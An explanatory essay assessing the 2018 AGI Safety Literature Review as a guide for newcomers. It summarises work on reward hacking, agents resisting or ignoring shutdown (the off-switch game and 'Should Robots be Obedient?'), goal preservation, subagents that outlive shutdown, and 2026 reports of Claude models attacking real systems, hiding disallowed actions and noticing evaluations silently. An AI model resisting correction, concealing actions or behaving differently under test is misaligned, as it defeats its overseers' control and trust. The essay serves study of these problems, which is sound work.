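# The 2018 "AGI Safety Literature Review" by Everitt, Lea and Hutter as an introduction to the field

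## What the review is and the idea of AGI behind it

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter, surveys research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It uses the term for any AI system that matches or surpasses human intelligence "in a wide variety of cognitive tasks". No such system existed in 2018. AI programs at the time played board games, played Atari video games or steered cars, and a program that could do one of these was usually useless at the others.

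Everitt, Lea and Hutter worked at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Hutter was known for a mathematical theory of ideally intelligent machines. Everitt was completing a doctorate, and a June 2018 technical report he wrote with Hutter, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, also lists him at the AI laboratory DeepMind. The three said they wanted the review to be an accessible and up-to-date collection of references for a young field. In the conclusion, they also hoped it would help new researchers enter the field and give traditional AI researchers an overview of its problems and design ideas.

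Everitt, Lea and Hutter give two reasons for studying AGI although nobody has built one. The first is precaution. An AGI that people cannot control could be a catastrophe, so it may be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely, just as a city may put up earthquake-safe buildings where earthquakes are unlikely. The second is scientific interest in how humans could control something more intelligent than themselves.

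Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had already published a long survey of the subject in 2014, covering proposals for society, for constraining an AGI from outside and for building one that is safe by design. Everitt and colleagues call it extensive and justify a new one on the grounds that the field has grown since then. Sotala commented on their draft.

The text has seven parts:

1. Introduction: the aims and the two reasons above.
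2. Understanding AGI: what intelligence is, and how it relates to goals.
3. Predicting AGI development: when AGI might arrive and what might follow.
4. Problems with AGI: a catalogue drawn from the plans of several research groups.
5. Design ideas for safe AGI: the proposed solutions, and by far the longest part.
6. Public policy on AGI: what governments and other bodies were doing.
7. Conclusions: two short paragraphs.

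The review exists in two versions. The full one, dated 22 May 2018, is on arXiv, an open repository of scientific papers. The shorter one was peer reviewed for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), held in Stockholm on 13–19 July 2018 according to ANU's record of the paper. It appears in the survey track of the IJCAI proceedings, on pages 5441 to 5449. To fit that space, Everitt and colleagues cut the passages on moral theory, designs inspired by the human brain, decision theory, "oracles" (systems that only answer questions) and "tripwires" (devices that make a dangerous system shut itself down), along with a short passage on the risks of AGI. They also shortened the list of references, and a footnote refers readers to arXiv for the full one. Because the review's purpose is to collect references, this matters more than the other cuts and makes the arXiv version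 the better one for a newcomer.

The introduction to that version uses the phrase "this chapter" where the IJCAI version has "this article". This suggests that Everitt, Lea and Hutter also wrote the text for a longer work. The most likely candidate is Everitt's doctoral thesis, which is from the same year and on the same subject, though a single word is weak evidence.

### Agents, rewards and alignment

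Most of the field's vocabulary comes from a simple model of an agent interacting with its environment. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its environment is everything it interacts with. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, illustrates these terms with a game. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward.

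With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, another guess may score better, and an intelligent player will notice this after a number of rounds and switch. Reinforcement learning trains an agent in this way, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function sets how much reward each outcome earns. It is very convenient because nobody has to explain the goal to the agent, just as a dog can learn a trick by working out what earns treats.

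An AI system trained with rewards can earn them without doing what its designers wanted. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), including Everitt, ask: "how do we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" They note that this is difficult partly because users have only an implicit understanding of what they want.

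Everitt and Hutter give two reasons why this is hard. The first is that human values are very specific. A universe in which one happy experience repeats forever contains plenty of happiness, but most people find it repulsive because it lacks variety and growth. It is hard to write down everything that such a universe lacks. The second reason is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. Reward measures how well the agent is doing, and a capable enough agent may find a way to short-circuit the signal and collect the maximum reward while doing nothing its designers wanted.

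### A formula for intelligence

The review takes its definition of intelligence from Hutter's earlier work with Legg. The two compared psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and found that they shared three features. An individual interacts with its surroundings, succeeds or fails at its goals, and has to learn because it does not fully know those surroundings. Legg and Hutter condensed these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

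Turning the sentence into a number takes a score for each environment and a way of adding the scores up. The score, V, is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect, and Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total never exceeds 1. Adding up is harder, because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. Simple ones therefore count for more. The complexity K of an environment is, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. (A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop will print it, while a long random string has no such shortcut.) Each additional bit halves the environment's weight:

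$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, E is the set of all admissible environments that a computer can describe, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities 2, 3 and 3 and weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A specialist that scores a perfect 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the other two gets 0.25. A generalist that scores 0.6 in each gets 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 0.30, so it ranks higher despite having no perfect score.

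Legg and Hutter make the same point with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue can only play chess, which has little weight because it is a single, fairly complex environment. It would rank below a crude program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked, picks the best-looking action nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random.

The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10. A more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but no intelligence test would accept that answer. Legg and Hutter conclude that using the razor well is part of being intelligent, and that a measure of intelligence should reward it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports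 judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the formula.

The choice of weights affects the ranking. Complexity depends a little on which reference computer runs the programs. Legg and Hutter show that changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small, but even one bit can change the ranking. In the example above, the specialist would win by 0.50 to 0.45 if its environment had complexity 1 instead of 2.

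The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years before. At every step, AIXI considers all the environments it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits events so far, works through every possible future and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute K in general, and the remaining calculation would be infeasible even if one could. The same problem makes it hard to measure real systems. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the measure in the limit, so building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

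Everitt and colleagues nevertheless write that every AI system of 2018 was less intelligent than a human by Legg and Hutter's definition. This is fair under the one-sentence version of the definition, since each system worked in a narrow domain, but Legg and Hutter did not go as far with their formula. They thought the human brain might be so specialised for human senses that a person's score was hard to guess, and perhaps not that high compared with some learning algorithms. The review bases its idea of AGI on the one-sentence version and makes little use of the formula.

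### From intelligence to danger

The definition does link intelligence to control. Everitt and colleagues reason that if two agents share an environment and have conflicting goals, the much more intelligent one will typically succeed. "Typically" is needed because Υ is a kind of average, and Deep Blue would still beat the table-keeping program at chess, whatever their overall ranking. The inference is safer when the gap in intelligence is wide and the contest is not confined to one game, which is the situation Everitt and colleagues have in mind.

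Two further claims turn this into an argument about risk. The first is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that essentially any level of intelligence can go with any goal. A highly intelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips, or to compute digits of π, will use its intelligence to do that, and will not realise that the goal is silly and turn to art or human happiness. Everitt and colleagues connect the thesis to David Hume, who held in 1738 that reason is the slave of passion.

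The other claim is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Improving itself makes an agent better at achieving whatever goal it has, and resources help with nearly any goal. If somebody switches an agent off or gives it a new goal, it will probably not achieve the old one, so it has a reason to protect both itself and its goal. In some cases, though, an agent might want to change its own goals, for example so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it.

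Together, the claims imply that a capable agent with the wrong goal will tend to resist correction and compete with people for resources, and will tend to win. They do not establish that an AGI will have the wrong goal, because the orthogonality thesis covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones a given training method will produce. The thesis does imply that good goals will not appear on their own as a system gets smarter, so designers have to put them there.

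All of this assumes that an AGI is an agent. Everitt and colleagues report an objection that the engineer Eric Drexler made to them privately in 2017. Drexler pictured AI tools doing a growing share of AI research. The research process as a whole could then become superhumanly intelligent without any component being an agent with long-term plans, and some of the safety worries would no longer apply.

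Bostrom and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern reply that such a thing may be possible, but they doubt that people would settle for it. The more tasks people hand to a tool, the more useful it becomes, so competing organisations will be tempted to turn their tools into agents. A system of specialised tools might also acquire the properties of an agent without anyone intending it. The dispute is therefore largely about incentives. Later events support Bostrom and Gwern on this point, as AI companies have put great effort into making language models act as agents.

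### How fast, and how soon

A system that has made itself better at AI research can find further improvements faster, which might lead to what the literature calls an intelligence explosion or a singularity. Everitt and colleagues summarize the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objections to this idea. He argues that thinking faster does not by itself make a system more intelligent, since a dog that thought faster would still lose at chess, and that the human level is not an obvious threshold. He also argues that returns to self-improvement may diminish, that physics may set a limit, and that growth that looks explosive on one scale of intelligence may look steady on another.

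Everitt, Lea and Hutter find these points "far from conclusive". They cite Bostrom's counterargument that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a person, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. They don't directly answer Walsh's point about measurement, which the Legg-Hutter formula somewhat supports. The formula's weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1, and any intelligence explosion measured on that scale must level off as it approaches AIXI. But if humans score near the bottom of the scale, an AGI could still far surpass them before levelling off.

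The arXiv version reports three surveys on when AGI will arrive. Seth Baum and co-workers asked 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference, whose median answer for superhuman AGI was 2045. Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed a larger set of groups, including the hundred most cited authors in AI, and got medians between 2040 and 2050. Katja Grace and co-workers asked researchers who had presented at two machine-learning conferences in 2015 when AI would do all tasks better than human workers. They received 352 replies, with a median of 2061. Doing all tasks better than human workers is a higher bar than reaching human level, so the later date need not mean that these respondents were more sceptical. Individual answers ranged from a few years to never, and respondents from Asia expected AGI more than thirty years sooner than those from North America. Such a large regional gap suggests that people were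 not reasoning from shared evidence.

Forecast dates have since moved earlier. Grace's team put a similar question to 2,778 researchers in 2023 and got 2047, and even that answer is now three years old. The earliest date the review mentions, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2029, is three years away. Everitt and Legg have since helped write *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), a thirty-author paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which is itself working towards AGI.

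One of the review's indicators that AGI is near has held up better than its predicted dates. David Jilk argued in 2017 that an AGI must be able to handle concepts and language, since otherwise it could neither draw on human knowledge nor deal effectively with the world. The arrival of systems with that ability would then be a sign that AGI was near. Large language models, the neural networks trained on very large amounts of text that underlie today's leading AI systems, have that ability. But Jilk's argument makes language a necessary condition for AGI, so meeting it removes one obstacle without showing how many others remain. The test was more informative in 2018, when AI systems still failed it, which was a reason to think that AGI was some way off.

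## The problems and proposed solutions it lists

Everitt and colleagues built their list of problems by comparing research agendas, which are documents where a group sets out the problems it thinks people should work on. Figure 1 of the review has a box for each of nine bodies of work and shows how their problems connect.

Six of the nine agendas were published. The broadest, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), covers social as well as technical problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote two, one on mathematical foundations and one on machine learning. The others come from DeepMind, OpenAI with outside co-authors, and UC Berkeley. The Berkeley agenda has almost no connection to AGI. Everitt and colleagues inferred the remaining three agendas from recent publications by ANU, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

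The figure is useful mainly because the groups used different words for the same things. MIRI wrote about "error tolerance", DeepMind about "interruptibility", and ANU and CHAI about "corrigibility". A newcomer who met these terms in separate papers could easily take them for separate problems. Everitt and colleagues sort the problems into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
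| Value specification | How can people give an AGI the right goals? | An agent in a boat-racing game collects points by going in circles |
| Reliability | How can they make it keep those goals? | An agent alters its own reward function while trying to improve itself |
| Corrigibility | Will it cooperate when people try to fix a mistake in it? | An agent disables its off switch |
| Security | Can it withstand adversaries? | Tiny changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it |
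| Safe learning | Can it learn without making fatal mistakes? | An agent jumps off a cliff during training |
| Intelligibility | Can people understand its decisions? | Researchers look inside an Atari-playing network to see how it represents the game |
| Societal consequences | How will it affect law, the economy, politics and war? | Governments race each other to lead in AI |

Everitt, Lea and Hutter describe the clusters as problems that appear in several agendas, but one cluster, societal consequences, appears only in FLI's agenda. They discuss it in the review's policy chapter.

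The 2018 solutions for security and safe learning were small in scale. Guy Katz and co-workers had found a way to prove facts about how a neural network behaves, and had used it on networks with 300 units, a tiny fraction of the size of today's language models. A standard game-playing agent makes roughly one million catastrophic mistakes, such as jumping off a cliff, while it learns. To prevent these, William Saunders and co-workers trained a second network on human examples to recognise and block dangerous actions. It prevented every catastrophe in simple settings, but in more complex ones it prevented a significant fraction, which would not be good enough for an agent with access to weapons.

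Everitt and colleagues add some less obvious problems that had received less attention:

- **Subagents.** An AGI may create helpers, for instance copies of itself on other machines, and these may keep running after somebody shuts down the original.
- **Malign belief distributions.** A hypothesis about the world may include simulated agents, and these would have a reason to influence anyone who makes decisions using that hypothesis. Paul Christiano raised this about the simplicity-weighted beliefs that AIXI uses. Everitt and colleagues are unsure whether it would affect any practical system.
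- **Agents embedded in the world.** The usual model separates the agent from its environment, but a robot is part of the world it acts on.
- **Multi-agent systems.** Many copies of one AI can learn in parallel, and it is then unclear what counts as the agent.
- **Reasoning about oneself.** Agents that reason about their own computations can run into logical paradoxes. Everitt and colleagues left this one out of the IJCAI version.

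Everitt, Lea and Hutter justify the list with what security experts call a security mindset, which means guarding against anything that is not guaranteed to go right. On that view, the biggest problem may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

### Value specification

The boat-racing agent comes from a 2016 experiment by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei at OpenAI. As Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the agent never finished the course in the game CoastRunners. High scores normally go with racing well, but the agent had found a bug that let it get a high score by crashing round in circles.

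One way to avoid such mistakes is to let the agent learn the reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches an expert and works out which reward function would explain the expert's actions. Pieter Abbeel and co-workers taught an agent acrobatic helicopter flight this way, and it became a better pilot than the human it had watched. However, training data collected in advance may not cover the situations an agent meets later. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) therefore puts the human and the agent in the same environment, so the agent keeps learning. The human can also do things purely as demonstrations without misleading the agent about the goal.

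Both methods need an assumption about how well people pursue their goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the agent cannot get this assumption from behaviour alone. They divide a person's behaviour π into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is how the person turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the result, p(R) = π. Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Watching more games will not show which is true, because a player with the opposite goal who plans as if that goal were reversed would make the same moves. In symbols, (−p, −R) fits the behaviour as well as (p, R).

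Armstrong and Mindermann find that Occam's razor does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. The reversed pair is about as simple as the true one, since it needs only two extra minus signs. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave like this, or that she always wants precisely the action she is taking. A realistic account of human goals and biases takes a longer program. An agent that guesses wrongly can do a lot of damage. Whatever it does, its loss would be at least half of the worst possible loss under at least one reward function that fits the evidence.

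The argument from simplicity is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could rig a language to give the true explanation the shortest description, and there is no settled definition of a "reasonable" language. Armstrong and Mindermann also don't think that learning human values is hopeless. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that designers could build into an agent. Even a very powerful agent would need such assumptions to learn human values.

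Preference learning is less demanding for people, who only have to judge an agent's behaviour. Paul Christiano and co-workers had a human compare short video clips of an agent, and trained a reward function to match the human's choices. If the human consistently marks down clips in which the agent falls off a cliff, the reward function gives falling a low reward. With a related method, Garrett Warnell and co-workers needed only 15 minutes of human feedback to teach an agent the Atari game Bowling. Everitt and colleagues suggest that preference learning requires weaker assumptions about human rationality, because stating a preference correctly may be easier than acting rationally. For example, someone who cannot fly a helicopter can still tell a landing from a crash. But raters can also make systematic errors, so preference learning only reduces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

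In the review, preference learning is one of many techniques, along with ideas such as learning values from stories. Preference learning later became a standard way to train chatbots. Raters compare two answers to the same question, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers the model scores highly. This only works if the raters can judge the answers. To help a human judge tasks that are hard to evaluate, Geoffrey Irving and co-workers had already proposed in 2018 having two AI systems debate which option is better and point out flaws in each other's arguments.

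Reward corruption occurs when an agent interferes with its reward instead of doing its job, as in the short-circuiting that Everitt and Hutter warned about. Agents that plan ahead using a fixed, preprogrammed reward function are much less prone to this, but an agent that is still learning its reward function may try to influence the training data to give itself an easy goal. Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and others found in 2017 that this incentive shrinks drastically if the agent can check the data against several sources. They also found the human actions used in CIRL much safer than the reward data used in ordinary reinforcement learning, although CIRL had worrying failures of its own.

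Getting AI systems to do what their developers intend is still difficult. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report of 9 October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about its Claude models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. As in the boat race, the systems did things their developers did not want, though the reward may not be the cause.

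### Reliability

Even if the designers get the goal right, the agent might change it, either on purpose to get more reward or by accident while improving itself. The argument that an agent has reason to protect its goal goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stephen Omohundro. It is reassuring here because it implies that the agent will leave a correct goal alone.

The review takes its formal version of this argument from Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. The argument holds under three assumptions:

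1. The agent predicts what may happen and judges it by the goal it has now. If it judged the future by whatever goal it would have by then, it could give itself a trivially easy goal and count that as success.
2. The agent can predict how changing itself would affect its later behaviour.
3. The goal does not itself favour such changes.

Many of the agents people were building in 2018 did not meet these conditions. "Model-free" agents learn which actions tend to pay off without predicting their consequences, so they fail the first. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, fails the second because it values each action as if the agent will act optimally from then on. The third is most doubtful when the agent learns its reward function, because the designers have not written down what it rewards. The argument also assumes that the agent has the intended goal, but training can produce a different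 one, a problem known as inner alignment.

The arXiv version also puts decision theory under reliability, because calculating expected utility raises subtle questions when an agent is part of its environment. Everitt and colleagues write that functional decision theory appears to avoid all the known weaknesses of its two main rivals. For this claim they cite only Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who proposed the theory, so a newcomer should not treat the question as settled.

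It is hard even to check whether today's language models will behave as well in use as they do in tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not mention it. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a good result is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use.

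### Corrigibility and the off switch

An agent that protects its goal has a reason to resist repair or shutdown, which is a problem if the goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues describe three ways to remove that reason.

The first is indifference, in which designers change the reward function so that the agent expects the same reward whether or not somebody shuts it down. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a simple version of this can be fragile. Once people are able to press the shutdown button, the agent gains nothing by resisting. But it will avoid getting into that situation if doing so brings even slightly more reward, for instance because it can use the button's parts for something else.

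The second is ignorance, which means building an agent that acts as if it will never be shut down. Q-learning fails the second assumption about goal preservation because it disregards future interference, but that property helps here, since an agent does not try to prevent interference it disregards. Stuart Armstrong showed that ignorance and indifference are equivalent in a certain sense. Neither gives the agent a reason to keep its off switch working.

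The third approach, uncertainty, does provide such a reason. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human values. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the uncertainty as a move by nature, which draws the action's value at random before the robot chooses.

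Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. The expected values are:

- Acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- Switching off: 0.
- Deferring to a human who never errs: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the human stops the action whenever it is bad.

Deferring is the best option because the human's decision carries information. If the human pressed the switch at random, at least one of the other two options would always be at least as good as deferring.

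Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring yields

$$0.7(1-e)(10) + 0.3e(-10) = 7 - 10e$$

This falls below 4 when e is greater than 0.3, and the robot then does better to ignore the human. The threshold equals the robot's chance of being wrong about the action. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, acting would yield 9 and deferring 9.5 − 10e, so it would ignore anyone who erred more than 5% of the time. A completely certain robot would defer only to a human who never erred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mainly when little is at stake, rather than at a fixed rate, but the same trade-off appears. They add that an unaccompanied toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car should not be able to switch it off.

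Researchers disagree about whether such an agent should sometimes ignore a shutdown command. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that it should, because a robot that always obeys can never do better than its owner's orders. They prove that a robot with a correct model of the human does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and does better unless the human is perfectly rational.

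The result depends on the model being correct. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out things the human cared about became less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. A robot whose model added irrelevant things was more obedient and still did well. They therefore recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. They suggest, for example, that a robot should follow its first ten orders and use them to check its model before making its own decisions.

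Carey considers it a bug, because people need an off switch most when something in the agent has gone wrong. In Carey's example, the agent has a 10% chance of a programming error that flips a sign in its reward function, so that it sees a large gain where the human suffers a large loss. In half of those cases, the faulty agent ignores the shutdown order and causes a loss of 50, which lowers the expected result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever orders she gives. If the designers hard-code the agent to obey the shutdown order, the human can get an average of 0.9, but this protection also fails if the agent can get around the off switch. Carey wants obedience to depend on one small component that people can verify, instead of on the agent's whole model of human values.

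Both sides accept that an agent with a wrong model may disobey when it should not. They disagree about whether an off switch should depend on the agent's judgement at all, and Carey's case is stronger on safety grounds. In the worked example, a robot that wrongly believed the action was 99% likely to be good would ignore a human who errs 5% of the time. It would earn 4 on average, whereas deferring would earn 6.5.

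*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a robot that uses a machine-learning model to estimate the human's utilities from what the human communicates. The main result is that if the human is only boundedly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty does not guarantee this, as the example with e above 0.3 also shows. A learning system that does not track its own uncertainty is therefore a risk. The model covers a single exchange, and extending it to repeated exchanges was still future work.

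### Intelligibility

In 2018, research on understanding neural networks was mostly exploratory. DeepMind gave game-playing agents tests from psychology, and Chris Olah and colleagues made pictures of the features that image classifiers respond to. For years afterwards, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them into components that people can interpret.

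In the December 2026 update, Lindsey explains that the team has shifted its focus to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the team needs to investigate real cases of misbehaviour. Another is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading it. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues.

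The tool that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of the newer work. One copy of a language model describes a pattern of internal activity in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the pattern from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

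## How well it served newcomers and what it left out

Everitt, Lea and Hutter cover a wider range of work than a newcomer was likely to find alone. They cite work on encrypting an AGI so that only someone with the key can read its answers, and on starting from the values that humans share with other mammals. They also cite a proposal for an agent that stays unsure which moral theory is correct, and so avoids anything that would be extremely bad under a plausible theory. They give most of these papers only a sentence or two.

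Larks, a pseudonymous writer who was then reviewing the field every year to advise donors, thought these short descriptions were probably the review's main value, because they give researchers many places to start. Larks also thought that a survey could raise the field's status, but found that this one introduced many important points without really arguing for them, so people who already knew the field would learn little.

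Ryan Carey, whose paper on off switches the review cites, was less satisfied. *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019), a write-up of a conversation about moving into safety research, includes his remark that there are "no great lit reviews yet". A commenter under a copy of the write-up called the review "OK", saying that it covered a lot of ground but was a couple of years old (it was only about eighteen months old when the write-up came out) and unsatisfyingly arranged. The commenter was probably Carey, since the comment corrects his remark in the first person.

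### How readers used it

Carey's advice to newcomers was mostly about practice. Carey said they should spend a month trying to reproduce a paper from a safety workshop, and that six months building a portfolio of reproduced papers was usually better than six months of mathematics. For reading, Carey suggested a newsletter, some series of online posts and, for people interested in theory, a different paper by Everitt.

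The review does not suggest a reading order, list prerequisites, include exercises or rank the problems. One reader who found it online asked which problems would be most important for a thesis, and whether anyone had drawn a graph of which ones must be solved first. Figure 1 connects related problems but does not show the order in which they must be solved.

Krakovna (2016), in *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research*, arranges much of the same literature by reader. Her list starts with articles for a general audience, followed by pieces for technical readers and overviews, and only then sorts papers by problem. (The list omits the review, but its newest entries are from 2017.) She puts the work by Christiano and co-workers on learning from human comparisons under "scalable oversight", which means supervising an AI system on tasks that people cannot easily check. That term also appears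 in Figure 1 of the review, but Everitt and colleagues discuss the same paper under learning a reward function and do not use the term there, so a newcomer looking it up would have to guess which section covers it.

Later lists that include the review treat it as a reference work. In December 2024, Linda Linsefors still had it among the technical research agendas on a page of links for AI Safety Support, a group that helps people get into the field. She explains that the page is for looking up something specific, and she sends newcomers who feel overwhelmed to another organisation. A list from around 2020 puts the review with other surveys of alignment, separately from the introductory material.

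Guides for beginners recommended other starting points. Gabriel Mukobi's *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* offers them a choice of three courses and an essay by Richard Ngo, and its extra readings at that level do not include the review. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, opens its *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025) with four works from 2024 and 2025.

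### How far to trust a one-sentence summary

Some ideas in the review are still clear in shortened form. For example, a newcomer can follow Everitt and colleagues' short paragraph on the work of Jarryd Martin and co-workers, who studied AIXI agents whose rewards all lie between −1 and 0. In that model, an agent that no longer exists gets a reward of 0, the highest possible. The agent may therefore destroy itself once it is intelligent enough to work out how, before it becomes dangerous.

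Their treatment of quantilization is much less helpful. They write that it can avoid over-optimization "under some assumptions", without explaining what it is. Jessica Taylor proposed that an agent pick at random from, say, the best-scoring 10% of the actions a person might take, instead of always taking the one with the highest score. No action is then more than ten times as likely as it would be if a person were acting, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great. To judge the proposal, a newcomer needs to know that this limit is reassuring if people rarely do much harm in that situation, but of little use if ten times the usual harm would be a disaster.

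Functional decision theory is a harder test because philosophers disagree about it. The arXiv version states that this theory appears to avoid "all known weaknesses" of causal and evidential decision theory. Two standard puzzles illustrate those weaknesses.

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has filled two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects. Because the money is already in place, the theory recommends taking both boxes, and players who do that usually leave with $1,000. Evidential decision theory evaluates a choice by what it is evidence for, and recommends taking only the second box.

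The other puzzle counts against evidential decision theory. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Under evidential decision theory, a person who enjoys smoking should quit because smoking is a sign of having the gene, even though quitting does not remove the gene.

Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its own decision procedure everywhere that output matters. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on that procedure, so the agent takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, the gene does not depend on it, so the agent smokes. The theory therefore avoids its rivals' weaknesses in both puzzles, though it may still have others of its own.

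In 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill described an agent who must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but visibly contains a bomb that will kill anyone who takes that box. A predictor that is almost never wrong put the bomb there because it expected the agent to choose the right-hand box. Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box, since agents who choose that way nearly always find no bomb and save $100. MacAskill considers this absurd when the bomb is in plain sight. Defenders of the theory reply that people should judge a way of choosing by all the situations it leads to, including the far more common ones without a bomb.

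Everitt and colleagues could not have cited an article from 2019, but Yudkowsky and Soares had already acknowledged in their paper that nobody had a full account of how to work out what would happen if a procedure gave a different output. Elsewhere the review cites both sides of a dispute, such as Ernest Davis's criticism of Bostrom and a reply to Davis, so a newcomer could easily take the absence of critics here to mean there was nothing to dispute.

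There are also some slips of fact:

- **Survey size.** Everitt and colleagues write that the survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, covered 550 people. That is roughly the number they invited. They approached 549 people and 170 replied, including 29 of the hundred most cited authors. People who took AGI seriously may have been more willing to answer, so the low response rate matters.
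- **Computing power.** Everitt and colleagues write that the computing power "available for AI" was doubling every three to four months. Their source, *AI and compute* (2018) by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, is about the computing power used in the largest training runs, which had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Much of that came from companies spending more on single projects, so the total available need not have grown nearly as fast.
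- **A name.** The reference list calls Hernandez "Fanny".

Other figures are sound. The claim that researchers from Asia expected AGI more than thirty years sooner than those from North America is a little cautious, since AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, gives averages of 30 and 74 years for the two groups, a gap of 44 years.

These mistakes don't undermine the review's main arguments, but because of them a newcomer should use it to find papers and then check each paper before repeating a claim about it. It also helps to look for later replies. Titles can change too, and the reference list gives Armstrong and Mindermann's paper on human preferences under an earlier one, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*.

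### What people were already discussing in May 2018

Everitt and colleagues discuss how to give an agent the right goal and how to make it keep that goal, but not whether training produces an agent with the goal that the reward describes. Suppose an agent learns to get out of mazes in which the exit is always a green door. It may have learned to look for exits or for green doors. It collects the same reward either way, so its designers will not find out which it learned until it enters a maze with a different exit.

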